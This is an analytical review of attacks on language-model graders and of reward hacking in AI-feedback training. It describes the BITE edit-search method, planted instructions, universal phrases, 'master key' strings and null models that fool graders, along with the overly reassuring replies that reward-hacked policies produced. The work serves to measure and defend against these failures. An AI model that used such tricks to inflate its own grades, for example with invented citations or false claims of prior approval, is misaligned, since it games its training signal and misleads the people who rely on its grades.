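# Adversarial optimisation against language-model graders and reward hacking in AI-feedback training

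## How language models grade answers and how the grades are used in training

A language-model grader, which many papers call an "LLM judge", is a language model that assesses another model's text. It either scores a single answer to a question or chooses between two. Developers turned to graders because human assessment is slow and expensive. They first used graders to choose between pairs of answers for training, and later to evaluate finished models as well. In training, a learning algorithm changes a model, called the policy, so that it produces more of the answers that earned high grades. This is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

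Adversarial optimisation against a grader is a search for texts that score highly whether or not they are good. A person can do this deliberately by submitting edited answers and keeping the edits that raise the grade. Training can do the same unintentionally, because the policy produces many answers and the algorithm reinforces those the grader scores highly. If the grades rise but the quality they are meant to measure does not, the result is reward hacking.

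### Scores and choices

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat a grader as a function. Its inputs are the texts to evaluate and a context, which holds the instructions, the criteria and perhaps a few worked examples. Its output is an evaluation. With one text the grading is pointwise and gives an absolute score. With two it is pairwise and gives a comparison. (Graders can also rank longer lists, but training mostly relies on scores and pairs.)

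A pointwise grader might give "8 out of 10" to an answer explaining that the sky is blue because air scatters blue light more strongly than red. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese language model, includes a real prompt for this type of grader. The grader must judge the answer's usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity, briefly justify its judgement, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. It must not mark an answer down merely because the reasoning that led to it was short.

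Developers can use the number the grader writes, or they can calculate a score from the probability it assigns to each possible number. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did the latter in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaging the numbers from 1 to 10 weighted by their probabilities. A grader that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 thus gives 7.5. This finer scale captures differences between answers that a whole number would hide, whether or not those differences reflect quality.

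In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question, marked A and B. If B claims that the sky reflects the sea, the grader might return "A". The recorded choice is called a preference label. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) posed the comparison as a multiple-choice question and used the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as the label, so a nearly even split counted for less than a strong preference. The order of the answers can affect the choice, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. If the grader gives an answer a probability of 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label records 70%.

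Some prompts include instructions to avoid such biases. The pairwise prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares the policy's answer with a high-quality reference answer, instructs the grader to avoid position bias and length bias. Such an instruction shows what the developers were worried about, but they have to measure whether the grader follows it.

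### From a grade to a training signal

Grades can influence the policy as training data for a separate reward model, directly as preference labels, or as the reward itself.

Grades can be used to train a reward model. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the grader chooses between them. From many such choices, the reward model learns to give any single answer a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards answers with high scores. Reward model training usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a standard choice. It converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the grader prefers the higher-scored one. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives about 73%, and 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities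 fit the grader's choices as closely as possible. Because only the differences between scores matter, the scores have no natural zero.

Until 2022, the labels in this pipeline came mostly from people, an arrangement called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, then replaced some of the human labels with labels from a language model. They kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and had the model produce 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, each based on one principle drawn at random from a written list of 16, called the "constitution". They trained a single reward model on both sets. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than policies trained only on human labels, but the comparison was not quite even. The older human labels probably rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers who judged the finished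 models had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared policies trained on human labels and on AI labels with a baseline model that had only learned to imitate example answers. On summaries, human evaluators preferred the AI-label policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-label policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference between the two policies was statistically significant. Evaluators rated 88% of the AI-label policy's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the baseline. The team estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Both policies wrote longer answers than the baseline, which may have raised their ratings, but evaluators still preferred them after a correction for length.

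That is decent evidence that a grader can stand in for human labellers in an ordinary training run, but weaker evidence that it can in a longer or harder one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, describes the substitution as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The risk depends on how closely the model's probability tracks the person's, and on what the policy learns where the two differ.

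Grades can be used directly as preference labels in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. Each label marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. Liu and colleagues note that DPO still has an implicit reward, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current model and its probability under the frozen copy.

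Even very small projects can use the method. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports an attempt to make the prose of a 0.6-billion-parameter model sound less like a machine's. A grader compared 382 pairs of the model's answers, twice each, and gave the same verdict both times on 307. The first training round used 89 pairs and took four and a half minutes on a graphics processor. The trained model won 18 of 24 blind comparisons on held-out prompts, lost 2 and tied 4. The only check on the grader's verdicts before training was that the two verdicts agreed, which removes inconsistent verdicts but not mistakes that the grader makes every time.

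The LLM-jp-4 team had a grader rate candidate answers one at a time and built its pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO) from the ratings, so pointwise grades can become pairwise labels. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another language model, describes combining pairs labelled by a GPT model with pairs from a simpler heuristic. The two sets improved different skills. The Olmo 3 developers also found that DPO helped only when the chosen and rejected answers differed strongly, so training depends a good deal on how the grader judges that difference.

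Training can use the grader's score directly as the reward. Lee and colleagues did this to avoid a problem they call staleness, in which a reward model learns from answers the policy wrote at the start, but the policy's answers look less and less like those as training goes on. They asked the grader to score every new answer from 1 to 10 and used the rescaled score as the reward. Evaluators preferred the resulting answers to the baseline's 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on dialogue. In the dialogue experiment, the grader was the same model as the policy before this training.

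A grader asked only for a score from 1 to 10 has to decide what quality means. With a rubric, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, quality is split into explicit criteria, the grader checks each one, and a formula combines the results into one number. For example, if someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, the rubric might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for sending the person to a doctor or pharmacist and 2 for plain language. An answer that warns about bleeding in plain language but never mentions a doctor or pharmacist gets 7 out of 10. Rubrics let reinforcement learning reach tasks such as medical advice or creative writing, where no program can check the answer as it could check a sum, but they make training depend heavily on the grader. Liu and colleagues point out that a rubric may also omit an important requirement or include an irrelevant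 one, and the reward will then mislead however fluent the grader's comments are.

Training often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to turn these rewards into changes in the policy. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If four answers get 5, 6, 6 and 9, the average is 6.5, so the algorithm makes the last answer more probable and the other three less probable, with the largest reduction for the first. If the grader overrates all four by a point, the average also rises by a point and the update is unchanged. If it overrates only the first by four points, that answer ties for the highest score and the algorithm reinforces it. A grader's errors therefore affect training when they differ between answers to the same prompt.

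*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model series, says that the company no longer uses conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, it uses rubrics and a "generative reward model", a grader that writes out its assessment, and trains with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The policy, which is the model being trained, also serves as the grader, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek says that this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small set of human annotations, but it gives no measurements to support the claim. The scoring could also be less robust, since a network that misunderstands something when writing an answer may well misunderstand it when grading. The grades also influence the final model indirectly, because DeepSeek first trains specialists for different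 domains in this way and the final model then learns from more than ten of them.

OpenAI, like DeepSeek, uses model-written grades in its training rewards. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, language models read transcripts during the training of recent OpenAI models and produce scores that inform the reward.

### What a grade is made of

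Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the grade as a sum:

grade = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is how well the answer does the task. Bias is what the grader predictably adds to or subtracts from the score for features other than quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Noise is the part of the score that varies randomly between gradings of the same answer.

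An example with invented numbers shows why bias and noise need separate terms. Someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is plain and correct, and it adds that the rice should cool quickly. Its true quality is 7, its bias 0 and its noise −0.3, so it scores 6.7. Answer B leaves out the cooling advice but has tidy headings and ends by describing itself as a complete expert guide. Its true quality is 6, its bias +1.5 and its noise +0.1, so it scores 7.6 and beats the better answer. If the same grader scored both answers a hundred times, averaging would remove the noise but not the bias, and B would still win by 7.5 to 7.0.

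Wang and colleagues define reward hacking from the same sum: during training the average bias grows while the average true quality stays level or falls. The definition concerns a trend, so a single overrated answer does not meet it. Here is an invented training run, with noise left out because it averages to roughly zero over many answers:

| Training step | True quality | Bias | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
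| 0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 500 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| 1,500 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 9.5 |

The average grade rises by one point in each interval, so someone who saw only the last column could not tell the three intervals apart. In the first 500 steps, nearly all of the gain comes from better answers, and the slight growth in bias does not count as reward hacking because quality rises too. In the next 500 steps, quality stays the same and the whole gain comes from bias. After that, the answers get worse while the grades keep rising.

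In a real run, usually only the last column is available. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe true quality directly, and a real grader's biases are hard to separate from one another and from its judgement of substance. They therefore add a bias themselves. They use an ordinary grader's score as the stand-in for quality and add a bonus of known size whenever an answer shows a chosen feature. This shows how much of the total comes from the stand-in and how much from the added bias, although the stand-in inherits the ordinary grader's own biases.

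Bai and colleagues had already observed the phenomenon in 2022, though they gave no equation for it. After too much training, some policies became overly harsh in response to harmful requests. Others attached stock reassurances to most of their replies, telling users that they were valued and cared for, whether or not the users were distressed. The team gave examples of this behaviour but did not measure how often it happened.

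Treating a higher grade as a sign of a better answer requires two assumptions. The first, style neutrality, is that a grader's verdict does not change when only the form of an answer changes. The second, grader independence, is that a grader's errors are unrelated to which policy it grades and to the errors of other graders.

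## What counts as an edit that preserves meaning

A test of style neutrality compares the grades of two versions of an answer that differ only in form. The test works only if both versions deserve the same grade, so the researcher has to know what the edit left unchanged.

An edit preserves meaning if the edited answer makes the same claims, reaches the same conclusion and gives the same support for it. Suppose someone asks how to treat a cold and gets this invented answer: "Zinc lozenges may shorten a cold in adults who start them on the first day, according to two small trials, so they are worth trying." Putting "zinc lozenges" in bold or moving the trials to the front of the sentence preserves its meaning. Deleting "may" does not, because the claim becomes more certain. Replacing "adults" with "people" extends the claim to children. Replacing "two small trials" with "research" keeps the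 claim and the conclusion but makes the support look stronger than it is.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, start instead from the verdict a text deserves. Let y\*(x, c) be the correct verdict on a text x under a criterion c, and let T(x) be the text after an edit. The edit belongs to the harmless class if, for every text in the domain,

y\*(T(x), c) = y\*(x, c)

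This definition does not depend on the size of the edit. Changing "some" to "all" can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. Whether an edit preserves meaning depends on the grading criterion, because making an answer more formal should change a grade for tone but not a grade for accuracy.

The two definitions mostly agree, but padding an answer with repetition is an exception. It keeps the answer's claims, yet a grader told to value brevity should mark it down. A higher grade is therefore clear evidence of score inflation only if the edit preserves meaning and the criterion does not reward the change in form. Real grading prompts often do not specify which changes in form should be rewarded. For example, the LLM-jp-4 prompt includes creativity as a criterion, so a livelier tone might deserve an extra point.

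### Checking an edit

Researchers can compare the two versions with an embedding model, ask a language model whether they mean the same, or have people read them.

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The check takes little computation and is repeatable. But one vector summarises the whole text, so a single word in a long answer has little effect on it, even if the word is "not" or "may". When Chen and colleagues edited sentences to strengthen a quantifier, the length changed by a median of only 3.2%. For 31 of 32 such edits, most human readers still agreed that the new sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed.

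A language model can answer a more precise question, such as whether the second version contains a claim that the first does not. But it may overlook the same things as the grader under test. The graders that Chen and colleagues tested noticed only about a fifth of removed hedges. If the checking model also misses a removed hedge, the researcher will classify the edit as stylistic and mistake any change in the grade for a style bias.

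Human reading is the standard that the other checks are meant to approximate, but it is slow, and people do not always agree. Chen and colleagues had three annotators read every edit. Before collecting data, the researchers decided to exclude any type of edit if average pairwise agreement fell below 0.75. Changes of format, register and word order all reached at least 0.97. The two types that lengthened a sentence failed, with 0.689 for padding and 0.404 for elaboration.

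Part of the trouble was that the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something. Most of the three annotators saw a change in the strength of the claim in 67% of the first 46 lengthened sentences. An automatic filter for such phrases cut this to 11% in a new batch of 46, but agreement between the annotators hardly changed. One annotator still thought that a more precise description changed the claim in 32 of the 46 cases, while the other two almost never did. Whether a longer answer has the same meaning therefore depends partly on what the reader counts as a claim, which is awkward because researchers often cite length as an example of style.

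People can also miss a false addition. Someone comparing two versions of an answer will see that one cites an extra book, but may not look it up.

### The eight edits in BITE

Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) present BITE in *Turning Bias into Bugs*. BITE is a black-box search that raises grades by one to two points on a nine-point scale through edits they describe as preserving meaning. A small helper model, Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, makes each edit by following a written instruction. As one check, GPT-5 compared answers before and after a single edit and rated their similarity from −1 to 1. The table lists these ratings alongside how each edit can change an answer's claims and support.

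| Edit | What the helper model does | GPT-5 rating | Possible effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Adds redundant sentences without new facts | 1.000 | None, if it adds only repetition |
| JSON layout | Rearranges the answer into labelled fields | 1.000 | May lose the links between claims |
| Markdown | Adds one or two kinds of formatting | 0.991 | Slight, since it may reword a little |
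| Emoji | Adds an emoji | 0.986 | Usually none |
| Irrelevant detail | Works in a tangential piece of information | 0.950 | Adds a claim |
| Claimed popularity | Adds that earlier evaluators approved of the answer | 0.940 | Adds a false claim |
| Cheerful tone | Rewrites the answer cheerfully at a similar length | 0.887 | May strengthen a claim |
| Invented citation | Appends a reference to a book that does not exist | 0.717 | Adds false support |

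Changes to length, layout, markdown, emoji or tone can preserve meaning, but any of them may alter it. Yang and colleagues illustrate the bias towards cheerfulness with a summary that calls a trial a wonderful success, which makes a claim about the result as well as sounding cheerful. In their example of the length bias, the answer to a question about the capital of France also says that Paris is a major European city and a centre for art. Both examples illustrate the underlying biases and are not outputs of the search, but the second contains the sort of new fact that the helper model's instruction forbids.

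The other three edits add content. An irrelevant detail may be true and leave the conclusion unchanged, but it still adds a claim to the answer. It also makes the answer less focused, so if anything the answer deserves a slightly lower grade.

The note about earlier evaluators is false and irrelevant to the question. It leaves the original answer intact and gives the grader a reason to approve of it. The invented citation fails the definition most clearly, because it changes the support for the answer. A grader that raises its score for a citation may be responding to apparent evidence without being able to look up the book. That is a serious weakness, but it is a failure to verify a source rather than a preference for a style.

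GPT-5's ratings do not follow this distinction. It rated the false note about evaluators higher than the cheerful rewrite, presumably because the note kept most of the original wording. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tone and citation edits preserve less meaning, but they keep both in the set. Their headline gains pool all eight edits, so some of the increase may come from false content.

The single-edit ratings also don't measure the effect of accumulated edits. BITE runs for 25 rounds and often edits an answer it has already edited. Yang and colleagues assessed the final answers by embedding similarity, which averaged 0.916 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.906 on Arena-Hard-Auto, two public chatbot benchmarks. They report that most edited answers stay above 90% similarity.

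These figures are good evidence that the search did not usually change an answer's subject. We can't tell from them whether the claims stayed the same, because a cosine of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the claims were kept. Yang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the original answers once for fluency and clarity, and those rewrites scored 0.926 and 0.868. By this measure, answers that may contain invented citations look about as faithful to the originals as copy-edited ones.

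Some answers also changed much more than average. The standard deviations are 0.119 and 0.132, and because the cosine cannot exceed 1, spreads that wide require at least a few answers to fall below about 0.75. Yang and colleagues infer from the high averages that human evaluators would not notice the manipulation, but the check included no human readers.

BITE is therefore best described as a search over edits, all but a few of which preserve meaning. Its results are relevant to style neutrality, but a cleaner test would leave out the citation and the note about evaluators, and would have people read a sample of the final answers.

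### Other attacks on graders

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compares 15 attacks on graders and 8 defences, and finds that no model family is consistently robust. Many attacks on graders are not designed to preserve an answer's meaning. Some add text aimed at the grader, and others discard the answer.

A planted instruction is a command to the grader hidden in the answer. It may leave the original answer intact, but its only purpose is to take over the grading. Such commands are fairly easy to spot. When Yang and colleagues ran a detector published by OpenAI, it flagged every answer with a planted instruction and none of the answers edited by BITE. They conclude that BITE's answers are indistinguishable from benign text, but the detector looks for planted instructions, so passing it is weak evidence that an answer kept its meaning. The note about earlier evaluators is a borderline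 case because it is also aimed at the grader but is a statement rather than a command.

A universal phrase is a short string that raises the grade of almost any text it follows. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina (2024) found such phrases by attacking one model, then used them against others. Some phrases got the maximum score regardless of the text before them. Graders that gave absolute scores were much more vulnerable than graders that compared two answers.

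*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. This model had an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the benchmark's correction for length.

The answer can also be almost empty. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that graders accept some very short strings, which it calls "master keys", as correct even though they contain no solution. The paper also presents graders retrained to resist them. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tried ten of these strings on six general-purpose graders. They took wrong answers that a grader had rightly rejected, replaced each with every string in turn, and counted a failure if the grader accepted at least one. Averaged over the six graders, the failure rate was 97% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 72% on the harder MATH set and 61% on questions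 from the AIME competition. Any single string would succeed less often, because each grader had ten chances to fail on every question.

Li and colleagues also searched for new strings, which worked much better when they replaced the original answer than when they were added to it. They fooled the general-purpose graders on over 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset when used as the whole answer. When added to the end of a wrong solution, they worked at most 23% of the time on the Qwen and Gemma graders and 27.5% on a small Llama grader.

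Edits that preserve meaning directly test how a grader treats two sound answers that differ in tone or layout, but people may disagree about whether an edit really kept the meaning the same. Testing the grader with an empty answer avoids this disagreement because accepting one is clearly wrong, but it does not show how the grader responds to differences in tone or layout between sound answers.

### Testing style and substance together

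A grader that gives every answer 7 out of 10 is perfectly neutral to style and perfectly useless. Chen and colleagues therefore use paired edits. One edit to a text changes only style and another changes only substance, and a good grader should respond only to the change of substance. They report two numbers for each grader:

- S, or invariance, is the share of style edits after which the verdict stays the same.
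- R, or sensitivity, is the share of substance edits after which the verdict changes.

The grader that always gives 7 has S = 1 and R = 0. A grader that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. A simple average would give both 0.5, so the two numbers have to stay separate.

The task was to judge whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. In the zinc example, reordering the clauses is a style edit. Changing "adults" to "everyone" widens the claim's scope, and changing "may shorten" to "substantially shortens" raises its strength. A model from one family wrote the edits, and a model from a second family checked that each edit changed only what was intended. The three annotators then decided whether the new sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which sentence had been edited. The graders came from other model families, so no model graded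 edits it had written or checked.

According to most annotators, 246 of 288 substance edits had the intended effect, and 96 of 190 style edits were kept. Seven graders then scored the sentences. To make the graders comparable, Chen and colleagues set a cut-off for each one so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the style edits. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive grader, responding to 56% of the substance edits, and Llama 4 Scout was the least sensitive, responding to 9%.

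All seven graders were more sensitive to edits that widened a claim's scope than to edits that made it stronger (0.383 versus 0.262 on average). They detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers but only 21% of removed hedges. For comparison, verdicts changed after 2.9% of format edits and 8.4% of reorderings. A policy trained against such graders could often make its claims more confident without being penalised.

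The measured sensitivity is low partly because the test counts a drop in score only if the score crosses the cut-off. A grader may lower its score slightly when a hedge disappears, and that drop could still be useful in training, where small differences in reward matter. The high invariance rests on only 96 edits of format, register and word order. After the exclusions, none of these were meant to add length, so the result doesn't show that graders have no preference for longer answers. The paper's abstract also claims that pressure to be accurate moves scope and strength in opposite directions, but the body lists this as not measured.

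Human annotation makes these tests expensive, and edits designed for one criterion may be wrong for another. For example, extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automates the design of the tests. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 reads a grader's specification, its code and some example inputs, and works out what the grader should detect. It then writes "recipes", each stating a kind of edit and its expected effect on the score, and generates test cases from them.

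GPT-5.2 checks whether each recipe suits the grader's purpose, whether each generated text makes the edit, and whether the expected effect applies to that text. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used. A recipe passes if at least six of ten sampled cases meet all the conditions.

Ludwick and Hsiao tested graders for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. SANE generated 133 recipes, of which 108 suited their grader and 77 passed every check. The Judge Reliability Harness, an existing tool that applies a fixed list of human-written edits, produced 21 that passed. SANE's tests exposed faults in all five graders, while the Harness found none in the professionalism and toxicity graders.

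To see whether the tests agree with human judgement, Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models as graders of faithfulness, meaning whether a summary sticks to its source, and compared this with a ranking of how well the same models matched human labels. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the older tool. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only 11 models and one criterion, and no people checked the individual tests. If GPT-5.2 misses the same subtle changes as the graders, some faulty tests will pass.

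GPT-5.2 judged that only 71% of SANE's cases from suitable recipes made the requested edit, even though a strong model had written them. BITE used a small, cheap model, so its instruction to leave the facts unchanged is weak evidence that they stayed unchanged.

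## How black-box search raises a grade

A black-box search submits a text to a grader, reads the grade, changes the text and submits it again. It needs only the grades, so it works on a commercial model whose parameters are secret. The simplest version makes random changes and keeps the highest-scoring text. BITE also learns during the search which of its eight edits have raised the grade.

### The search loop

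BITE works on one question at a time. It keeps a pool of up to three versions of the answer and stores each with its grade. At first the pool holds only the original answer. Yang and colleagues then run 25 rounds of these steps:

1. Draw one version from the pool at random.
2. Encode the question and that version as a vector of 384 numbers, using a small embedding model.
3. Choose one of the eight edits with an algorithm called LinUCB.
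4. Have the helper model make the edit.
5. Get a grade for the new version and subtract the stored grade of the version it came from. The difference is the gain, which can be negative.
6. Update the record for that edit and add the new version to the pool. If the pool now holds four versions, drop the one with the lowest grade.

Suppose the original answer gets 6. In the first round, the search adds markdown and the grade rises to 7. In the second, it happens to draw the original again, adds an emoji and gets 6. In the third, it draws the version with markdown, lengthens it and gets 8. The pool now holds four versions, so the search drops one of the two graded 6. Most of the remaining versions already contain an edit, so new edits tend to build on earlier ones.

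No step compares a new version with the original, so a version whose meaning has drifted stays in the pool as long as its grade is high enough.

### How the search chooses an edit

Choosing the edit is a contextual bandit problem, a name that comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In the contextual version, the payout also depends on information the gambler sees beforehand, here the question and the current version of the answer. LinUCB, short for "linear upper confidence bound", comes from a 2010 paper on choosing news articles for individual readers.

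For each edit b, LinUCB calculates

xᵀθ(b) + α √(xᵀA(b)⁻¹x)

and picks the edit with the highest result. Here x is the vector from step 2. The first part is the gain the algorithm expects from the edit, given its estimated weights θ(b). The second part is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A(b) records how often the search has used the edit and on what sort of text, so the bonus shrinks as the edit is used more. The exploration weight α sets how much the bonus counts.

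With a single feature that always equals 1, the formula reduces to simple arithmetic. A(b) becomes 1 plus the number of tries, and the expected gain is the total gain so far divided by A(b). With α = 1, three edits might compare like this:

| Record of the edit | Expected gain | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tries, each with a gain of 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | √(1/4) = 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Never tried | 0 | √1 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
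| One try, no gain | 0 | √(1/2) = 0.71 | 0.71 |

The search picks the first edit again. If that try gains nothing, the edit's total falls to 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, which is still higher than the untried edit's. After a second failure it falls to 0.50 + 0.41 = 0.91, and the search picks the untried edit.

The real vectors have 384 features, but this example is closer to BITE's situation than it may seem. The published algorithm starts each question with an empty record, and 25 rounds allow about three tries per edit. The versions are all variants of one answer, so their vectors are similar. The search can learn which edits have worked on this answer, but it has little chance to learn which versions each edit suits. The vector also leaves out the current grade. An edit that gained a point on a version graded 6 cannot gain anything on a version graded 9, and the algorithm has no direct way to represent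 that.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Yang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about regret, which is the gain the search gives up by not choosing the best edit. If the best edit for a version would gain 1.0 on average and the search picks one that would gain 0.4, regret rises by 0.6. With d features, K kinds of edit and T rounds, the theorem bounds the total regret, with high probability, by a quantity of the order of

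dK√T + ζdKT

apart from constants and logarithms.

The first term is the regret from learning. Quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles it, so the regret per round shrinks as the search goes on. It is larger when there are more features or more kinds of edit, because there is more to learn. The second term is the regret from assuming that gains depend linearly on the features, and ζ is the root-mean-square error of that assumption. More rounds do not remove this error, so the term grows in proportion to T and the regret it adds per round does not shrink.

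The BITE paper describes the method as provably robust because of this result, but the bound guarantees nothing at the budget tested. With 384 features, 8 edits and 25 rounds, the first term is 384 × 8 × 5, or about 15,000 points. On a scale from 1 to 9, the scores of two edits of the same version cannot differ by more than 8 points, so regret over 25 rounds cannot exceed 200, whichever edits are chosen. Leaving constants aside, the first term would fall below that limit only after about 147,000 rounds, and the second only if the linear model were accurate to about 0.003 of a point.

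The theorem also assumes a particular exploration weight, α. If repeated grades vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, its formula gives an α of at least 50, compared with 1 in the example above. At 50, the bonuses would far exceed the expected gains, and the search would mostly cycle through the eight edits regardless of their results.

Evidence that the learning helps therefore has to come from experiments. Yang and colleagues cite the bonus's steady decline over the 25 rounds as unambiguous evidence that the search learns. But the bonus depends on which edits the search has used and on which texts, not on the grades, so it would shrink in the same way if the grader returned random numbers.

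### The measured gains

Yang and colleagues ran BITE against five graders. The mean gains were 2.01 for Qwen3-235B, 1.91 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.36 for o3-mini and 1.35 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The paper presents these as gains on a nine-point scale, but they probably mix that scale with the narrower ones used for pairwise comparisons. In a separate test with Qwen as the grader, the gain was 2.69 for single answers and 1.42 for pairs, which average 2.06, close to the 2.01 reported for Qwen overall. The gain for single answers is therefore larger than the headline figures. In the experiments on defences, the mean grade with no defence in place rose from 6.35 to 8.55 on AlpacaEval and from 6.09 to 8.50 on Arena-Hard. In pairwise grading on AlpacaEval, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average rose from −0.83 to 0.27, so answers that had lost most of their comparisons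 now won slightly more than they lost.

The headline success rate of over 65% comes from the hardest setting. BITE counts as successful on a single answer if it raises the score by at least one point, and it did so on about 94 to 96% of questions in the groups for which the paper's results are clear. With pairs, it has to turn the verdict in the edited answer's favour, and it did so 65 to 79% of the time.

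The choice of helper model made little difference. Replacing Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B with GPT-4.1-Nano changed the gain against Qwen from 2.69 to 2.87 for single answers and from 1.42 to 1.48 for pairs.

Yang and colleagues compared BITE with three simpler methods to find out what produces the gains. In the first, a model rewrites the answer once to make it clearer. In the second, the search keeps its pool and its 25 rounds but can only apply that same rewrite. In the third, the search has all eight edits but picks among them at random. The table shows the average rise for single answers, separately for factual and subjective questions.

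| Benchmark and type of question | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, factual | 1.38 | 1.86 | 2.73 | 2.85 |
| AlpacaEval, subjective | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.85 |
| Arena-Hard, factual | 2.17 | 3.02 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| Arena-Hard, subjective | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.27 |

Random edits achieved 96 to 98% of BITE's gain here, and 87 to 92% in pairwise grading. In direct comparisons, BITE's final answers won or tied against those from random edits 91% of the time, but the average difference was only 0.1 points. LinUCB therefore contributes little, and most of the gain comes from having the eight edits and 25 attempts, so a much simpler attack could do nearly as well.

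The gains were larger on factual questions than on subjective ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that presentation can bias a grader's judgement of correctness. That may be right, but the results don't show whether the factual answers were correct before the edits. If a correct answer got a 5 because it was curt, the edits may have made its grade more accurate.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by testing incorrect maths solutions, which persuasive wording doesn't correct, so any rise in score it causes is inflation. Persuasive language raised scores by up to 8% on average across six benchmarks, and larger graders were not much more resistant. Appeals to consistency had the largest effect, and combining techniques increased the bias. The effect looks a good deal smaller than BITE's, though the tasks and scoring are too different for a direct comparison.

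BITE also scored higher than attacks that plant instructions in the answer, which gained between 0.65 and 1.29 points. BITE had an advantage in this comparison because it had 25 attempts and each planted instruction had only one. PAIR, a search method from jailbreak research, also had 25 attempts. It gained 1.86 points with DeepSeek-R1, almost as much as BITE's 1.91, but did clearly worse against Qwen, gaining 1.28 points to BITE's 2.01.

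JudgeDeceiver is a white-box attack that uses the grader's gradients to optimise a text. Yang and colleagues report that BITE beats it even when JudgeDeceiver has 600 optimisation steps, but their figures support this for only two of the three small graders. On the third, Qwen3-8B, JudgeDeceiver reached 2.00 and BITE 1.91. On a small DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, JudgeDeceiver gained nothing, because it optimises for the first words of the grader's response, which in this case are part of the reasoning.

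### Better answers and lucky grades

Some of BITE's gain may reflect better answers. The single rewrite, whose instructions ask for a clearer and more helpful answer without new facts, produced about half of BITE's gain in every row of the table, and a reader might agree that a clearer answer deserves a higher grade. BITE's own edits mostly don't aim at clarity, but headings can make a long answer easier to follow, and a helper model asked to add them may also tidy the prose. Yang and colleagues did not have people grade the answers before and after, so their experiments cannot separate better answers from inflated grades.

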